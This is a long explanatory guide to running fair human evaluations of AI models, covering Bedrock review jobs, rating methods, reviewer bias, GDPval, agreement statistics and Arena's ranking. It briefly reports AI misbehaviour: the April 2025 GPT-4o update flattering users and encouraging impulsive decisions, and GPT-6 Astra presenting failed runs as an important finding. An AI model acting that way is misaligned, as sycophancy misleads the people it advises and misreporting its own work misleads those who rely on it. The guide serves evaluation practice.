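Most of the decisions that keep a human review fair are made before anyone reads a model's reply. Suppose an online shop has narrowed its choice to two models for answering customers' emails. Its own staff can compare them in a human evaluation job on Amazon Bedrock, which leaves nearly all of these decisions to the shop.

### The question, the reviewers and the prompts

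Answers to "Which reply is better?" are hard to interpret, because one reviewer may reward accuracy and another warmth. The shop will learn more by asking separately whether the reply gets the returns policy right and whether a customer would understand it. Bedrock allows this, since a job can include several metrics, each with its own description and rating method. The sample job in AWS's *Create a human-based model evaluation job* has one metric for coherence and one for accuracy. For accuracy, reviewers choose between two replies, but both could be wrong. It would be more useful to have reviewers mark each reply as acceptable or unacceptable, which would show whether it is right.

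The vendor's customer supplies the reviewers by entering the email addresses of a "work team". The shop's service staff know the returns policy and will notice a wrong deadline. Shoppers are better judges of whether a reply is clear, but they could easily overlook the error. Anyone who has already argued for one of the models should not be on the team.

The customer also supplies the prompts, because human review jobs have no built-in datasets. According to AWS's *Create a custom prompt dataset for a model evaluation job*, reviewers see a prompt's reference answer if it has one. A reference answer helps them catch factual errors, though it may also lead them to favor replies that resemble it. The dataset can include ready-made replies from models outside Bedrock. The limit is again 1,000 prompts.

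A random sample of real emails, with personal details removed, is better than a set of prompts written for the test, because written prompts tend to be clearer than what customers send. In an experiment with *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, omitting context such as where to find the data in the attached files. Expert graders then rated GPT-5's work lower, and the model had particular trouble working out the missing context.

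### One reply at a time or two

Bedrock has five rating methods. AWS's *Review a human-based model evaluation job in Amazon Bedrock (console)* describes how the final report displays each one.

| Rating method | What the reviewer does | What the report displays |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up/down | Marks each reply as acceptable or unacceptable | Percentage of thumbs up for each model |
| Five-point scale, single reply | Rates each reply from 1 to 5 | Histogram of the ratings |
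| Choice buttons | Picks the better of two replies | Percentage of replies preferred for each model |
| Five-point scale, comparison | Marks which of two replies is better and how strongly | Histogram of preference strength |
| Ordinal rank | Ranks the replies, starting at 1 | Histogram of the ranks |

AWS's *Creating your first model evaluation that uses human workers* states that an evaluation job covers at most two models. Ranking them therefore provides little more information than choosing between them.

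Reviewers who see two replies side by side can notice differences too small to change a rating on a 1-to-5 scale. But the comparison doesn't show whether the better reply is good enough, or how bad the other one is. In GDPval, professionals compared models' work with a human expert's. Patwardhan and colleagues then took comparisons that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts how serious the failures were. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and nearly half were "acceptable but subpar". In the remaining 23%, the second expert thought the model's work was better. The shop should therefore ask reviewers to choose between the two replies and to give each one a thumbs up or down.

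Reviewers also need a way to record a tie. With Bedrock's choice buttons, reviewers pick one preferred reply, but on the five-point comparison scale the customer can define the middle point as a tie. The rule for counting ties can change the headline figure considerably. A model that wins 30 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 50 scores 30% if only wins count, 40% if a tie counts as half a win, and 50% if a tie counts as a win.

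AWS tells customers to define the important points of each scale in their instructions. For the shop, 5 might mean "I would send this unchanged", 3 "I would send this after rewording it", and 1 "This tells the customer something false". A trial with about twenty replies will show whether the reviewers understand the definitions the same way. Reviewers should also give reasons for at least some of their verdicts, as GDPval's graders did. None of Bedrock's five methods collects written reasons, so the shop would have to collect them separately.

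### Hidden names and random order

A reviewer who knows which company's model wrote a reply may judge the company instead of the reply. Reviewers may also favor whichever reply they read first. AWS's instructions for human review jobs do not mention hiding model names or shuffling the replies. The customer can preview the reviewers' screen and should check it for model names.

Always showing one model's reply first can make it look better than an equally good model. Suppose reviewers have a real preference in 80% of pairs, split evenly between Models A and B, and pick the first reply in the other 20%. If A's reply always comes first, A wins 40% + 20% = 60% of the comparisons. With 200 pairs the margin of error is about 7 points, so A's lead would look real. If each model comes first in a random half of the pairs, the expected result is 50%.

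A customer who supplies ready-made replies can shuffle them without relying on Bedrock. Every line of the file must use the same two model names, but these can be "X" and "Y". For each prompt, the customer tosses a coin to decide which model's reply goes under X, and records the result in a private list. The percentages in Bedrock's report then mix the two models' ratings, so the customer has to calculate each model's percentages from the individual ratings and the list.

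Graders can sometimes identify a model from its output even when its name is hidden. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from file names but left the style and content of the work unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name, so graders who recognized these habits could have known which model they were judging.

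### How many reviewers per prompt

Bedrock lets the customer assign one, two or three reviewers to each prompt. If the shop can collect 300 judgments, it could use one reviewer on each of 300 prompts or three on each of 100. Miller's formula for repeated runs also applies to repeated reviews. Suppose the share of reviewers who would prefer Model A is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across prompts. The standard error is then 2.9 points with 300 prompts and one reviewer per prompt, and 3.7 points with 100 prompts and three reviewers per prompt.

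It is therefore better to spend the money on more prompts, as long as several people share the work. But with only one reviewer per prompt, the shop can't tell how often reviewers disagree. A good compromise is to run two jobs, one with 50 prompts and three reviewers per prompt, and one with 150 prompts and one reviewer per prompt, which also makes 300 judgments in total.

Each prompt stays available to the team until enough people have reviewed it, so one fast reviewer may end up judging most of the prompts. The shop should decide beforehand how many each person can review, or the result may largely reflect one employee's taste.

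AWS's description of the finished report mentions no measure of reviewer agreement, and histograms and percentages don't show how often reviewers agreed. If two reviewers each give a thumbs up or down to 100 replies and the report shows 50% thumbs up, they may have agreed on every reply, approving the same 50 and rejecting the rest, or they may have disagreed on every one. Bedrock saves each worker's ratings in the customer's storage folder, so the customer can check how often the reviewers agreed.

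The customer should also check for missing ratings, since reviewers may decline a task and a model may fail to answer a prompt. Bedrock calculates its results only from the ratings it receives. If reviewers mostly skip the longest replies, the results will provide little information about those replies.

### What sways reviewers apart from quality

Longer replies often contain more useful information, so a high win rate for them does not prove that reviewers are biased toward length. A cleaner test is to add a few sentences with no new information to a model's reply and have reviewers compare it with the original. If they prefer the padded version, they are rewarding length alone.

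Formatting can be part of the quality, since a cluttered spreadsheet is harder to use. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a longer prompt telling it to check its work, inspect the layout and avoid unnecessary words. More than half of its PDF files had contained stray black squares, and none did with the new prompt. Serious formatting errors in its PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate against human experts rose by 5 points. Better presentation probably accounts for much of the gain, but checking for mistakes may also have helped, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

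A confident tone can hide errors from a reviewer who does not know the subject, as with the wrong answer about the €80 coat. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how the group's researcher Anson Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article he had already written, using the same survey data. The result looked fine at first glance, but Ho noticed that Claude had explained one of the survey's findings with several claims the data did not support. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, he still thought it would be easier to rewrite the article from scratch.

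A tired reviewer is less patient about checking facts and may judge by length, layout or tone instead. At three minutes per pair, 200 comparisons take ten hours, so the shop should spread them over several days and shuffle the prompts so that those at the end of the file don't always get the least attention.

Reviewers may also paste the replies into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The shop would then be paying for human review but getting a model's judgment, possibly of its own replies. Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that models often favor their own responses.

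These influences differ in strength from one task to another, so the shop should measure them in its own review.

| Influence | Check |
|---|---|
| Length | Pair a reply with a padded copy of itself |
| Formatting | Show some pairs as plain text |
| Confident tone | Plant well-written replies with a known error |
| Flattery | Include emails from customers who are angry or mistaken |
| Order | Show some pairs twice, in opposite orders |
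| Fatigue | Repeat some of the first pairs near the end |
| Use of AI | Ask reviewers for reasons and compare their verdicts with those of popular chatbots |

A few checks of each kind will reveal only large effects. If reviewers accept 6 of 20 planted errors, the estimated miss rate is 30%, but its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 15% to 52%.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Pleasing the user at the expense of honest or sensible advice is called sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

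OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that automatic evaluations of a model update generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which OpenAI gives a small number of users the new version and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt "slightly off", but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and no test measured it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because the users in the A/B test liked it.

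An A/B test of this kind measures whether people like a reply. Flattery is pleasant, so a flattering model can do well on the test while giving worse advice. OpenAI had made this more likely by adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the update. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User approval counted in both the training and the test. A larger A/B test would have measured that approval more precisely, but it would not have exposed the problem.

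OpenAI's account is an early assessment of its own mistake. It gives no figures for the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update. They also can't tell how much each change in training contributed. But the company had little reason to invent the embarrassing admission that it overruled a warning from its own experts.

The testers' unease was too vague to decide the release, since people also feel uneasy about harmless changes in tone, but it was a good reason to look more closely first. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and says it will hold back a model over behavioral problems even when the A/B results are good. The shop can also test for sycophancy by including emails from customers who demand a refund they are not entitled to. Reviewers should judge whether the reply applies the policy correctly, not whether it would please the customer, who would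 probably prefer the refund.

### Expert graders in OpenAI's GDPval

GDPval is a much more expensive form of human review. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in fields such as law, nursing and finance. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and had people from the relevant occupation grade the results. Graders saw the request and the reference files, and ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work.

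Each model did every task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the human expert's work. That makes 9 comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. At a little over an hour each, the comparisons for one model add up to about a year of full-time work for one person. AWS's sample code for human jobs sets a limit of one hour per task, so many graders would run out of time if a customer copied it for work like this.

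The best of the seven models was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work was as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. Favoritism is unlikely to explain its top ranking, because OpenAI ran the test and Anthropic is a competitor. The 47.6% counts ties as successes for the model, so Claude was further from parity than the figure suggests. The expert won the other 52.4% outright, and if there were any ties, Claude won fewer than 47.6% outright.

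The margin of error depends on how much the nine comparisons for each task resemble each other. It would be about 2 points if they were fully independent, and nearly 7 if all nine always agreed, since there would then be only 220 independent results. The true margin is in between. Graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of them called a tie.

The graders' written reasons are more informative than the win rates. Claude was strongest on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy, including following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Gemini and Grok often failed to deliver promised files or to use the data they were given. An accountant who can fix formatting but must not miss an error might reasonably choose GPT-5, even though its win rate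 was lower than Claude's.

GDPval covers only work that a person can do alone at a computer with complete instructions. It leaves out tasks that depend on proprietary software or conversations with colleagues, and the model can't ask questions. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 had matched the experts by February 2026. That month, Ho tried to hand over three tasks from his own job and couldn't use any of the results. For one, Claude Code built an attractive, working website for an economic model, but many of its forecasts differed widely from the original's, which someone who didn't know the original would not have noticed.

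### Epoch AI's hand grading

Epoch AI later extended Ho's experiment. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas of the group's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that each model received about the same background information as a new employee, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help. The score is the share of the requirements for an employee's work that the model met, so 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

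Hong and colleagues describe errors that a test with fixed answers could easily miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. Both models completed the steps of their task, and a person had to know the purpose of the work to see that the result was unusable.

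These errors fit the wider pattern of the October round. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Models fell short on open-ended tasks such as designing informative experiments and interpreting the results, and those with public weights struggled even with well-defined tasks. Newer models still fall short. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index of benchmark results, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, but Hong found in November that it did not meet the standard for an employee.

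In October, Hong and colleagues gave both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra an average of 65%, but 11 tasks are too few to show that two models are equally good. If the difference between their scores varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error for the average difference is about 17 points. This uses a multiplier of 2.23 instead of 1.96 because there are so few tasks. Even with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin would be 10 points, so one model could still be clearly better than the other at this kind of work.

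The choice of tasks also affects the average. Epoch dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it well enough on the first try. This is sensible for a test of what models still can't do. But if a model averages 65% on 11 tasks and would score 100% on a twelfth, including that task would raise its average to 68%.

With a small panel, scores also depend on how strict the individual graders are. If equally qualified graders differ in strictness with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of three graders has a standard error of 5.8 points, and adding tasks does not reduce it. This affects a comparison between two models less, because a strict grader marks both down. It has more effect on a finding that a model falls short of an employee, which depends on how high the graders' standard is. Including unlabeled work by real employees would show how high that standard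 is. METR did this with human-written code fixes in its study of SWE-bench Verified.

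## Measuring how far reviewers disagree

Two people who review the same reply often give different verdicts, sometimes because one has made a mistake and sometimes because they want different things from a reply. Agreement statistics measure how often verdicts differ, but finding the reason takes further checks. The statistics can also mislead if the sample is lopsided.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

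Suppose two members of the online shop's staff compare the same 100 pairs of replies from Models A and B.

| | Reviewer 2 prefers A | Reviewer 2 prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 prefers A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Reviewer 1 prefers B | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of pairs that get the same verdict from both, here 70 out of 100, or 0.70. Some of this would occur by chance. Each reviewer prefers A 60% of the time. If both chose at that rate without reading the replies, they would agree on A in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the pairs and on B in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which makes 0.52 in all. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

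κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. With only 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 0.19, so the true kappa could be from about 0.19 to 0.56.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

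Alpha pools all the verdicts to estimate how often reviewers would disagree by chance. In the example, 120 of the 200 verdicts favor A and 80 favor B, so two verdicts drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 120 × 80 / (200 × 199) = 0.482. The reviewers disagreed on 0.30 of the pairs, so alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.482 = 0.378, almost the same as kappa. The advantage of alpha is that it also works with missing ratings, more than two reviewers and numerical scales. On a five-point scale, a common version squares the distance between ratings, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5.

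| Measure | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Always worth reporting, but includes agreement by chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Two reviewers who sort the same items into categories (a weighted version suits rating scales) |
| Fleiss's kappa | Categories, with the same number of reviewers for every item, usually three or more |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of reviewers, with or without gaps, on categories or scales |

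If the shop has six reviewers and assigns three to each prompt, different people will review different prompts, so it should use Krippendorff's alpha.

If reviewers can call a tie, the raw agreement rate depends heavily on how strictly the evaluator defines a match. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas from different AI systems. Two people gave the same verdict 44% of the time and picked opposite winners 10% of the time. In the other cases, one called a tie and the other picked a winner.

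### When nearly every reply is acceptable

Suppose the two reviewers now mark 100 replies as acceptable or unacceptable. Both accept 90, and each rejects five that the other accepts, so raw agreement is 90%. But each accepts 95% of the replies, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05.

Both figures are correct. The reviewers agree on most replies because they accept nearly everything, but they have not both rejected the same reply. This should worry a shop that wants the review to catch bad replies, although ten rejections are too few to show that its reviewers can't recognize them.

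In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items in a check and the other accepted 199, which gives 99.5% raw agreement and a kappa of exactly zero. On a question in the same study whose answers were more evenly split, the annotators agreed on 99.25% of 400 items and kappa was 0.985.

Percent agreement and kappa can also rank two sets of ratings in opposite orders. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether models' answers were correct. The physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from a small Gemma model and 82.9% of those from a larger one, but kappa was lower for the small model (0.62 against 0.66). Only 13.6% of the small model's answers were correct, so much of the agreement on them would be expected by chance.

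That study also reports an adjusted kappa meant for lopsided samples, which sets chance agreement at 50% for a yes/no question. This adjusted kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one, or 0.80 in the shop's case, so it adds no information beyond the raw agreement. The shop would do better to publish the full table of counts and repeat the trial with more bad replies in the sample.

### Published levels of agreement

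Recent studies of model output cover a wide range of tasks and reviewers. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), two physicians checked medical answers against a list of criteria. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had experts with at least a master's degree choose between long research reports. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), experts compared short stories, and in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), trained writers and general readers compared literary passages by people and by AI. Crowd workers rated how well assistants support users' control over their own decisions for *HumanAgencyBench* (2025). *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate replies to people with mental health problems.

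| Task | Reviewers | Sample | Agreement | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the clinical answer correct? | Physicians | Answers from five models | 80–89% raw, kappa 0.56–0.66 | *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* |
| Does the medical answer meet a criterion? | Two physicians | 911 criteria | Kappa 0.51 | *JHealthBench-L* |
| Which research report is better? | Three experts per pair | 5,651 pairs | 71% raw, kappa 0.43 | Lv and colleagues |
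| Which story is better? | Three experts | 500 pairs | 77–85% raw | *Rubric Curriculum RL* |
| Which literary passage is better? | Trained writers | 3 readers per pair | Kappa 0.41–0.67 | *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* |
| Which literary passage is better? | General readers | 19 or 21 readers per pair | Kappa 0.08–0.26 | *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* |
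| Does the answer support the user's control? | 468 crowd workers | 900 answers | Alpha 0.32, one worker against the average of the others | *HumanAgencyBench* |
| How good and safe is the mental health reply? | Three psychiatrists | 360 replies | Alpha −0.20 to 0.21 | Jafari and colleagues |

Agreement tends to be higher on questions with checkable answers. Among the research reports, kappa was 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts. Expertise also seems to help, as with the literary passages, but the psychiatrists' results show that it doesn't guarantee agreement.

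The rows are hard to compare because agreement depends on which outputs the reviewers are given. Experts agreed more often about stories than about research reports, although taste presumably matters more in fiction. But Lv and colleagues had given the experts only the two best reports for each question, which makes the choice harder. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) tested this effect and found that agreement rose when reviewers compared only the most distinct systems, but did not improve when they compared only the best ones. GDPval's 71% agreement is therefore ordinary for long professional work and does not suggest poor graders.

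The usual verbal labels don't help much either. Lv and colleagues call their kappa of 0.43 "moderate", following a scale from 1977. Jafari and colleagues use a threshold from Krippendorff that treats any alpha below 0.67 as too low for drawing conclusions. None of the kappas or alphas in the table is clearly above 0.67.

### Why reviewers disagree

Reviewers may disagree because some are careless, the instructions are vague, the question is hard, or their tastes or values differ. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for causes of disagreement in two large collections of human comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Reviewers' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then sorted samples of the disputed pairs by apparent cause, allowing several causes per pair.

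| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preferences rather than reviewers' mistakes. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because when one reply is long and the other short, length is a plausible reason for a split even if one of the reviewers was clicking at random. The researchers also had trouble agreeing with each other on the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6 for each collection.

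There is better evidence that unclear criteria lower agreement. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts rate 200 conversations in which one person supported another. The median weighted kappa was 0.77 for how much practical advice the supporter gave, but only 0.29 for whether the reply conveyed an understanding of the other person's feelings. The supporters were people, not models, but a shop that asks reviewers whether a chatbot "understands the customer" can expect the same difficulty.

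More precise instructions can increase agreement between reviewers. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), annotators had to decide whether a chatbot that changed its position had a principled reason or had merely given in. Kappa was 0.52 in the pilot. The researchers then required a word-for-word quotation as proof of a principled reason, told annotators to choose "gave in" when in doubt, and added a category for borderline cases. Kappa rose to 0.74. Part of that gain may come from the rule for doubtful cases, which makes annotators give the same answer whether or not it is right.

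Careful experts with clear instructions still disagree on hard questions. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review about 10% of its submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. The two reviews of suspicious tasks in SWE-Bench Pro also differed on dozens of tasks. Such cases occur unevenly, which an average can hide. Across three benchmarks in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), the share of items with low consensus ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the benchmark and criterion.

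The psychiatrists are the clearest case of reviewers disagreeing because they hold different values. They had detailed definitions for every rating and a 90-minute practice session, yet one of them gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5 on stating the limits of AI. Another psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4 on this point, and the strict one gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the strict psychiatrist said a reply needed to remind the user explicitly that they were talking to an AI and not a professional to get a high mark. The lenient one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

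Jafari and colleagues argue that better measurement cannot remove this kind of disagreement. A clinic could remove it from the ratings by writing the reminder into the instructions, but it would then be choosing one psychiatrist's standard over the other's. The very low alphas also exaggerate the problem for comparing models, because alpha falls when one psychiatrist is consistently stricter than the other, and that difference largely cancels out when each psychiatrist rates every model.

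### How to tell the causes apart

The shop can also build repeat ratings, test items and written reasons into its review to help separate these causes. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) collected repeat ratings after a long delay and in reverse order, and used pairs of identical replies as test items, which any attentive reviewer should recognize.

| Cause | Repeat ratings | Test items | Written reasons |
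|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Verdicts change | Frequent failures | Missing, or don't fit the reply |
| Vague instructions | Mostly stable | Passes | Reviewers define the criterion differently |
| Hard question | Verdicts may change | Passes the easy ones | Doubts, or conflicting claims of fact |
| Taste or values | Stable | Passes | Same facts, different priorities |

If random slips were the only cause of disagreement, two reviewers would agree with each other about as often as each agrees with their own earlier verdicts. Suppose the shop's reviewers repeat their own verdict on 90% of pairs but agree with each other on only 70%. Slips then account for about 10 of the 30 points of disagreement, and lasting differences between the reviewers account for the other 20. Clearer instructions might remove those differences, but more careful work would not.

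A handful of test items will identify only the worst reviewers. Asking reviewers to explain their choices is more informative, particularly if they have to reconsider their explanations later. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each choice. Months later, they judged whether their own and each other's explanations made sense. If nobody who had chosen a label still accepted their own explanation for it, the label counted as an error; otherwise, it counted as a legitimate difference. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second to cover 500 items, so most buyers could afford this method only for a sample of disputed replies.

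Reasons can also reveal a misunderstanding that many reviewers share. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 disputed labels for harmful conversations. Some annotators had labeled a conversation as financial harm and therefore didn't label it as non-violent crime, although the instructions allowed both. Repeat ratings would not have revealed this, because the annotators would probably have made the same mistake again.

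### What more reviewers add

Suppose each reviewer recognizes the better reply 70% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The majority of three reviewers is therefore right 78% of the time, and the majority of five is right 84% of the time. With enough reviewers, the majority would almost always be right.

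The gain is much smaller if the same replies fool everyone. Suppose a quarter of the pairs contain a confident error that misleads nine reviewers out of ten, while nine out of ten get the other pairs right. Each reviewer is still right 70% of the time overall. But a majority of three is right on only 2.8% of the misleading pairs and 97.2% of the others, or 74% in all, and no number of reviewers can raise this above 75%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule, which is that a large majority still gets wrong every case in which shared circumstances make most voters wrong. It also gives a formula for the number of independent voters that would be equivalent to n correlated ones:

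effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

Here γ is the correlation between two voters' errors. In the example it is 0.57, so three reviewers are worth only 1.4 independent ones.

*Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) found such a blind spot among people marking objects in remote-sensing images. A majority vote of independent annotators gave fewer false alarms than a chain of people checking one annotator's work, but it missed just as many objects, probably because everyone overlooked the same obscured ones. Language models can share errors even more closely. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models predicted share prices, and their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors were independent. The shop may benefit more from adding a reviewer from another department than from adding one from the same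 department.

### Is disagreement error or information?

Majority voting treats the minority's verdict as an error, which is reasonable if the question has a right answer. If two reviewers say a reply gives the correct returns deadline and one says it doesn't, someone has misread the policy. Voting also gives the buyer a single verdict per reply, which a decision usually requires.

The opposing view is that disagreement can reflect real differences in interpretation. It goes back at least to Aroyo and Welty in 2015, whose work *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) summarizes. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labeling, goes further and calls majority voting a form of discrimination, because the largest group of reviewers outvotes the people a text affects on questions such as whether it is offensive. The psychiatrists' ratings suggest a related objection to averaging,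 since the average of their 2 and 4 would be a 3, which represents neither standard.

Keeping every verdict also means keeping some mistakes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies labels for hateful and offensive posts and argues against discarding the minority view, but acknowledges that with three annotators per post, a 2–1 split may only mean that one annotator misread the post. *STABLEVAL* (2026) takes a middle position by estimating each reviewer's typical errors and each item's ambiguity, then giving partial credit instead of a hard verdict. Its rankings changed less than majority-vote rankings when the set of reviewers changed. A stable ranking can still be wrong if most of the reviewers share a bias.

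The shop should look up the answer to a question of fact, or take a vote if it can't, but it should report the split on a question of taste, because voting exaggerates the majority's preference. Suppose that for every prompt, 60% of customers would prefer Model A's tone and 40% Model B's. Single reviewers would give A a 60% win rate on average, while majorities of three would give it 65% and majorities of 101 about 98%. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found lasting groups with different tastes among readers of AI and human stories. One group, mostly lay readers, valued accessible and varied language. Such differences help explain why studies with different readers reach opposite conclusions about AI fiction.

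### How disagreement hides small differences

Errors by reviewers pull the win rate toward 50%. If Model A's reply is better on 60% of prompts and reviewers recognize the better reply 70% of the time, A wins only 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of comparisons. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for the number of independent judgments, without ties, that a review needs for a 90% chance of detecting such a lead:

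n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the win rate's distance from 50%, so a win rate of 56% requires about 731 judgments. The table shows the rule applied to Model A, on the assumption that reviewers' errors are independent.

| Reviewer is right | Two reviewers agree | A's win rate | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 60.0% | 260 |
| 82% | 71% | 56.5% | 630 |
| 70% | 58% | 54.0% | 1,640 |

At the 71% agreement found for research reports, the shop would need more than twice as many judgments as with perfect reviewers. Finding no significant difference after 200 judgments would not show that the models are equally good. Models are often closely matched. On the coding platform BigCodeArena, 41% of the model comparisons Lee examined had win rates between 40% and 60%.

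Using three reviewers per prompt would cut the prompts in the last row from 1,640 to about 815, but would raise the number of judgments to about 2,450. The extra judgments are worthwhile only if prompts are scarce, as in a Bedrock job, which is limited to 1,000 prompts.

Three reviewers may be far too few if the shop wants to know the range of opinion on each reply. In simulations for *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), a metric that counted wins worked better with more items and fewer ratings per item, but a metric based on the distance between models' scores and human ratings needed at least 25 ratings per item, even with 1,000 items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) notes that reviewers carry their habits from item to item. Allowing for this raised the best number of raters from 40 to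 100 on one set of safety ratings.

### Agreement on the wrong verdict

Two reviewers can agree perfectly and both be wrong, as when both accept the confident answer that the coat is back at €80. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, shows that a whole panel can be consistent without measuring what the organizer wants. In the paper's data, three experts and five crowd workers rated 1,600 summaries of news articles, 100 from each of 16 systems, under the same instructions.

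The crowd workers agreed well with one another. Their average rating had a reliability of 0.82 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the quality they were rating. But the correlation between their average and the experts' was at most 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The crowd's ratings depended partly on the source article, while the system that wrote the summary explained only about 1% of their variation, no more than chance would produce. The system explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings. Ranking the 16 systems by the crowd's ratings would have produced an almost random order, despite the workers' high agreement.

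The study does not prove that the experts were right, and seeing each other's scores before their final round probably raised their agreement. But unlike the crowd's ratings, theirs distinguished between systems. The shop can run a similar check by including some replies from a model it knows is much weaker. If the reviewers agree but rate the weak model as highly as the other two, their verdicts can't help the shop choose.

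## Turning human votes into a ranking

The online shop has only two models to compare, so it can rank them by counting wins. Arena, launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, ranks hundreds, and voters have never compared many pairs of them directly. Arena's statistical method is well established, but the scores also depend on who votes, what they ask and which models the developers choose to enter.

### From votes to scores

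Visitors to Arena compare two unnamed models in what the site calls a battle. They can pick a winner or call a tie, and the site reveals the names after each vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count toward the ranking only if visitors cast them while the models are anonymous.

A plain win rate would favor models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 that gives every competitor a strength π, which is a positive number, and assumes that

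P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

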